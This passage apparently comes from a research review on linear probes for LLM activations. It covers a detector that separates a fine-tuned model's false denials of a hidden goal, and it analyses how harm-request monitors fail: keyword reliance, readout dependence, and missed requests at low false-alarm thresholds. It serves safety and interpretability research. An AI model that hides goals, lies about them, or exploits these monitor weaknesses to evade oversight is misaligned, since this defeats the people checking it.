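The strictest control uses the same words for the lie and the truth. Hollinsworth and colleagues had two fine-tuned versions of a model deny having the same hidden goal, which only one had. A detector trained on other falsehoods separated the denials with an AUROC of 0.995, while a classifier that saw only the text would be at chance. The detector's training labels did not depend on which version produced the activations, so it could not have learned to treat traces of one version's fine-tuning as a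 sign of lying. However, the detector was a small transformer that read many layers and tokens, and a linear decoder would have to pass the same test to show that the model represents dishonesty in an abstract format.

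## Harmful requests across categories and readouts

A request for help with fraud rarely uses the same words as a request for a recipe, whereas a lie can use exactly the same words as a true statement. This difference in vocabulary makes harmful requests easy to detect, but it also makes it hard to tell what a detector has learned. A model might represent "harmful" as one variable shared by fraud, violence and self-harm. But even if the model has no such variable, a decoder could recognize every category in its training data by vocabulary alone.

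### Fifty-five decoders

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, fitted a linear decoder for each of 55 categories of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. Each decoder learned to separate ten harmful questions from ten prompts in Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B. On held-out data from the same sources, accuracy averaged 0.90 for the output of the attention step, where a layer brings in information from earlier tokens. It averaged 0.89 for the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output. (With 20 prompts per decoder, the tenth held out for testing amounts to two prompts.)

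Shah and colleagues also tested the decoders on data from outside the original dataset, using 100 harmful prompts from the HarmBench benchmark and 100 school mathematics problems. They combined the decoders by taking the highest of the 55 scores for each prompt. Averaged across layers, accuracy fell to 0.65 for the attention output and 0.60 for the residual stream, compared with 0.5 for calling every prompt safe. Most of the errors were harmful requests that the decoders missed. The decoders missed fewer in the middle layers, so the averages understate the accuracy of the best layers.

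To see how many dimensions the 55 directions span, Shah and colleagues put the decoders' weights into a matrix and computed its singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, in decreasing order. The square of each is the part of the weights' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The *effective rank* at 95% is the smallest K for which

(σ₁² + … + σ_K²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ 0.95.

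K was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. If all 55 directions have equal length and the same pairwise cosine c, the first component's share is (1 + 54c)/55, so c must be about 0.95. The directions were nearly parallel, as they would be if the model had a single harm variable.

A shared comparison group could produce the same result. Suppose the categories have nothing in common, so that their average activations are perpendicular vectors h₁, …, h₅₅ of length 1, and the average for the safe prompts is a vector s perpendicular to all of them. Every direction h_k − s then contains −s, and the cosine between any two directions is

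|s|² / (1 + |s|²),

which passes 0.95 once s is a little over four times as long as each h. The 55 decoders may therefore agree mainly on what Alpaca prompts look like. Their highest-scoring words support this suspicion. The decoders for weapons and data theft, taken from different layers, shared nine of their top ten words, among them "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the". Decoders for related harms were also no more alike than the rest, since clusters of the weights matched the data set's own groups of categories no better than chance. A fairer design would give each category its own harmless counterpart, such as questions about lawful investments for investment fraud.

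### What an untrained network can detect

In a 2026 report, Maruyama and Pace followed seven categories of harm through 39 saved versions of the open model Olmo 3 7B, from its random starting weights to the finished chat model. For each category, they subtracted the average activation for Alpaca prompts from the average for up to 1,000 harmful ones. On new prompts from the same sources, the AUROC was already about 0.9 or higher in versions near the random starting weights.

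An untrained network has learned nothing about harm, but its activations still depend on the words in the prompt. Suppose each token j in the vocabulary has a random vector e_j, and the activation x is roughly the average of these vectors over a prompt of T tokens. If token j occurs n_j times, the decoder's score is

w·x = (1/T) Σ n_j (w·e_j), summed over all tokens j.

This is a keyword classifier that counts the words and gives word j the weight w·e_j. Any high score from a trained model could come from the same mechanism.

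To remove the shared words, Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary. In early versions of Olmo, the AUROC for some categories fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, but violence and privacy stayed near the maximum even at the random starting weights. An untrained network has not learned which words are synonyms, so some other cue must have survived the rewriting. That cue may have been length and punctuation, because Maruyama and Pace asked for the harmful set to keep the length and punctuation of the training prompts but did not ask for this in the harmless set.

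*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had already introduced a stricter test, in which GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt but kept its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". When Maruyama and Pace compared the original prompts with these cleaned ones, the untrained network's AUROC was only about 0.5 to 0.7, and it rose during training. When they used harmless prompts that GPT-4o had also rephrased, the untrained network scored higher again, because the two groups now differed in sentence structure. The gradual rise on the cleaned prompts is better evidence than the near-perfect scores on the original data that the model learns something about harm.

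Wang and colleagues used the cleaned prompts to test decoders trained in the usual way. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B, with decoders trained to separate AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, from Alpaca.

| Test prompts | Share the decoder called harmful |
|---|---|
| Harmful, original | 99.5% |
| Harmless, same sentence structure | 79.4% |
| Harmless, rephrased | 4.0% |

Simple classifiers based on word counts were 84% to 100% accurate on the original data sets. Wang and colleagues conclude that such decoders learn phrasing and trigger words. That conclusion is fair for the decoders, but it doesn't show that the model lacks a code for harm. No harmless prompt in the training data had the form of a harmful one, so form and harm were perfectly aliased, as the fiction game and lying were in the previous section.

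Some of their other results are harder to interpret because each test set contained only harmful or only harmless prompts. A decoder trained on Alpaca and BeaverTails, a set of harmful prompts and replies, flagged only 29% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. It flagged 14% of the harmless instructions in Dolly, so a lower threshold might have improved its performance. But a Llama 3.1 70B decoder trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 0.5% of HarmBench and 5.4% of Dolly. Because it flagged harmless prompts more often than harmful ones, moving its threshold probably wouldn't fix it.

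In the finished Olmo model, the directions for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drugs lay fairly close together, hate speech and discrimination lay further out, and privacy was the clearest outlier. The seven never merged into one direction. Much of this arrangement was already present at the random starting weights, so it partly reflects which categories share words. Steering separated the early directions from the later ones more clearly than AUROC did. Directions from about 100,000 training steps onwards could change how often the finished model refused requests, but Maruyama and Pace could not reliably do this with the earliest ones.

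### Two directions in the same layer

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports much better transfer than Shah and colleagues or Wang and colleagues did. The study covers 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, consisting of a base model, a chat model and an "abliterated" model from each of four families. An abliterated model is a copy of the chat model that no longer has the direction that triggers refusals. Each harm direction came from 100 AdvBench prompts and 100 Alpaca prompts.

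Before fitting the directions, Llorente-Saguer stripped the final punctuation from every prompt. All the AdvBench prompts ended with a full stop and almost none of the Alpaca prompts did, so a classifier that checked only the last character had an AUROC above 0.99. Without the final punctuation, the mean AUROC over all the test data was 0.982. The table gives the AUROC for each source. XSTest is a set of safe prompts with alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

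| Harmful prompts from | Against Alpaca | Against safe XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (new prompts) | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

The abliterated models scored within 0.003 of the chat models, so the decoder doesn't depend on the model's tendency to refuse.

Oddly, the look-alikes were easier to distinguish from harmful prompts than ordinary instructions were. Perhaps the direction ignores alarming words, or perhaps XSTest's short questions differ in form from the harmful instructions. XSTest also pairs its safe prompts with unsafe ones that use the same alarming words, and a comparison within those pairs would have been harder. Llorente-Saguer's baselines included random directions, which scored between 0.54 and 0.74 after a sign flip where needed, but did not include an untrained network.

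The main complication is the *readout*, the rule for turning a prompt's many activations into one. In the four chat models, Llorente-Saguer compared two readouts of the same layer. One takes each unit's largest value over the prompt's tokens, and the other takes the activation at the last token of the chat template, just before the model starts its reply. The harm directions from the two readouts were about 73 degrees apart, yet each had a mean AUROC of 0.99 with its own readout.

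Llorente-Saguer calls these directions nearly orthogonal. Their cosine is about 0.3, however, roughly ten times what two random directions would typically have. They also worked on each other's activations far better than the angle suggests. If the noise were equal in all directions, turning a decoder by 73 degrees would lower its AUROC from 0.99 to about

Φ(0.3 × 2.33) ≈ 0.76.

The measured values were 0.983 for the largest-value direction on last-token activations and 0.940 for the last-token direction on largest-value activations. As with the truth decoders, the plain cosine predicts transfer poorly.

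The two directions are still not interchangeable. When Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction from the layer and fitted new decoders, the AUROC fell by 0.19 to 0.40 for the last-token readout but changed by at most 0.02 for the largest-value readout. A researcher who had used only the last-token readout might have concluded that the layer's harm signal was mostly gone. Taking the largest values also discards information about which token each value came from, a loss of detail comparable to that in a brain scan. A harm direction is therefore specific to both the model and the readout, and finding the one that later layers use requires an intervention.

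### High AUROC and missed requests

A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many harmful prompts, because it runs at a single threshold and a busy service can tolerate few false alarms. Llorente-Saguer's directions had an AUROC of 0.982, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, they caught 79.7% of harmful ones on average. The simpler difference of averages had an AUROC of 0.975 and caught 70.6%.

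The normal distribution explains why such a small difference in AUROC matters so much. The separation s that gives an AUROC of Φ(s/√2), as in the section on truth, also sets the detection rate:

detection at 1% false alarms = Φ(s − 2.33).

Under the formula, an AUROC of 0.982 corresponds to 74% detection and one of 0.975 to 67%, a difference close to the measured gap. Detection is lower than the formula predicts when the scores of harmless prompts have a long tail. ShieldGemma, a dedicated safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.939 on the same data but caught 30.4% of harmful prompts, while the formula predicts 44%.

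Even a detector that catches 79.7% of harmful requests can raise many false alarms when such requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a million requests would produce 797 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so only about 7% of the flags would be correct.

### Directions that rotate

The direction also changes from layer to layer. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, studied how four chat models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters represent posts about self-harm. They fitted a decoder at every layer and computed the difference between the average activations for self-harm posts and for other posts. The table gives the range across the four models for each of two sets of social media posts.

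| | X-Sensitive | SH-Detection |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the best decoder | 0.70 to 0.82 | 0.92 to 0.97 |
| Mean cosine between directions in neighbouring layers | 0.76 to 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.92 |
| Mean cosine between the first and last thirds of the layers | 0.22 to 0.29 | 0.14 to 0.38 |

Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros conclude that an early direction does not transfer to late layers, but they measured cosines, not the accuracy of a transferred decoder. Rotation across layers is also compatible with an abstract format, because a decoder is fitted and used at one layer. The format is abstract if the direction at that layer stays the same across kinds of self-harm post. The errors on X-Sensitive are more direct evidence about this. Decoders tended to miss posts that used figurative language, and they wrongly flagged mental health advocacy and descriptions of other people's crises. Both kinds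 of error suggest some reliance on the usual vocabulary of self-harm.

Gemma 3 4B had the best decoder on X-Sensitive but the least separation along its difference of averages. On SH-Detection, that separation was 1.18 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.80, while the decoder reached 0.97. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros infer that Gemma spreads the signal over many dimensions. Another possible reason is that a few units with very large values dominate the difference of averages, since the raw separation was 6,767 in Gemma and 3.1 in one of the Llama models on the other data set.

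Further training rotates harm directions too, and the effect on detection varies. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, applied decoders from four base models to chat and reasoning models built on them. The directions turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In Llorente-Saguer's Gemma models, chat training turned the direction by 73 degrees. The base model's direction still had an AUROC of 0.922 in the chat model, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it detected only 17.5% of harmful requests, compared with 75.1% for the chat model's own direction.

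### Reversing a statement with one word

Negation can change whether a statement is harmful while leaving nearly all its words in place. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, wrote pairs of harmful and safe statements, such as a prejudiced claim about a group and its denial. In one data set of 625 pairs, the two statements differed by the word "not", which appeared in about 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones, so its presence alone is almost no help in predicting the label.

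They used *Contrast-Consistent Search*, a method that needs no labels. It adds "Yes" or "No" to each statement and looks for a direction along which the scores for the two versions are confident and add up to 1. One of their measures, the *contradiction index*, is

CI = p(safe, Yes) · p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) · p(harmful, No),

where each p is a score between 0 and 1. CI is high when the model seems to accept both statements or reject both. In the larger of the 16 models, CI differed by an average of 0.073 between negated and reworded pairs. Replacing "not" with the meaningless "ttt" changed it by 0.322. The scores therefore depended on the word "not" much more than on how the researchers had built the pairs.

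Accuracy was more modest. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, it reached 0.75 in 28% of layers, and in smaller models in 1.6%. A decoder can get that far without combining "not" with the rest of the sentence. Suppose its score is a sum of one part for the claim and one for "not", and "not" always pushes the score towards harmful. When the harmful statement contains "not", both statements in the pair can be right. When the safe statement contains it, the safe one scores higher than the harmful one, so at most one can be right. The highest possible accuracy is

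0.53 × 1 + 0.47 × 0.5 ≈ 0.76.

Only layers that score clearly above this figure show that the model represents the meaning of the whole statement. Prejudiced claims are also usually false, so a decoder could pass by detecting falsehood or disagreement instead of harm. Sadiekh and colleagues could separate harm from both by adding harmless false statements.

### Evidence for a shared harm code

The most direct test of a shared variable is to fit a decoder on all categories but one and test it on the last, which gives a CCGP across categories. Shah and colleagues tested each decoder within its own category, and Maruyama and Pace tested theirs on general collections of harmful prompts. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) came closer by leaving out whole benchmarks, which had different mixtures of harms. Over nine models and seven benchmarks, the best single-layer decoder had an AUROC of 0.941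 when trained on all the benchmarks. Its average on a left-out benchmark was 0.842, with a range from 0.751 to 0.975.

The fitting method affected how much scores dropped on left-out benchmarks. Sim and Park combined scores from all layers, using either logistic regression or a difference of averages at each layer. On familiar benchmarks, logistic regression scored 0.954 and the difference of averages scored 0.911, but both scored 0.889 on left-out ones. A poor transfer score may therefore be partly due to the decoder overfitting its training data.

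For some categories, a single shared direction leaves out part of what a model treats as harmful. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) removed the shared harm direction from the directions of 11 categories and steered models with what remained. Some remainders still made harmless instructions look harmful to the model, while others carried mainly the topic. The order of the categories was similar in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

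Testing a decoder on new wording requires the same care as testing it on new categories. Translation changes almost every word, and *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) fitted decoders only to English prompts, then tested them on other languages. The decoders transferred worse to languages with less training text, but this was visible only when the harmless prompts closely resembled harmful ones.

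Tsatsos combined several of these controls. Each test on XSTest held out one type of prompt along with its unsafe partners. The decoders beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On prompts from another collection, the advantage was 0.03 to 0.20, and the decoders flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. They had learned more than keywords, but they were partly detecting whether a prompt sounded harmful.

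The comparison still needs an untrained network with the same architecture. An AUROC of 0.95 is weak evidence if the untrained network scores 0.90 on the same split, much weaker than 0.80 would be if the untrained network scored 0.50. The researcher should repeat this baseline with several sets of random weights, because Maruyama and Pace found that decoders trained on random labels sometimes scored far from chance, although they averaged 0.51.

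A comparison with an untrained network can't replace the harmless look-alikes. A model learns during training that "poison" and "toxin" are related, so a decoder that detects only dangerous topics would transfer to new words and outperform a decoder fitted to an untrained network. Evidence for an abstract harm code therefore requires a decoder that separates harmful requests from matched harmless ones, in a category and a wording absent from the decoder's training data, on a test where decoders fitted to untrained networks stay near chance.
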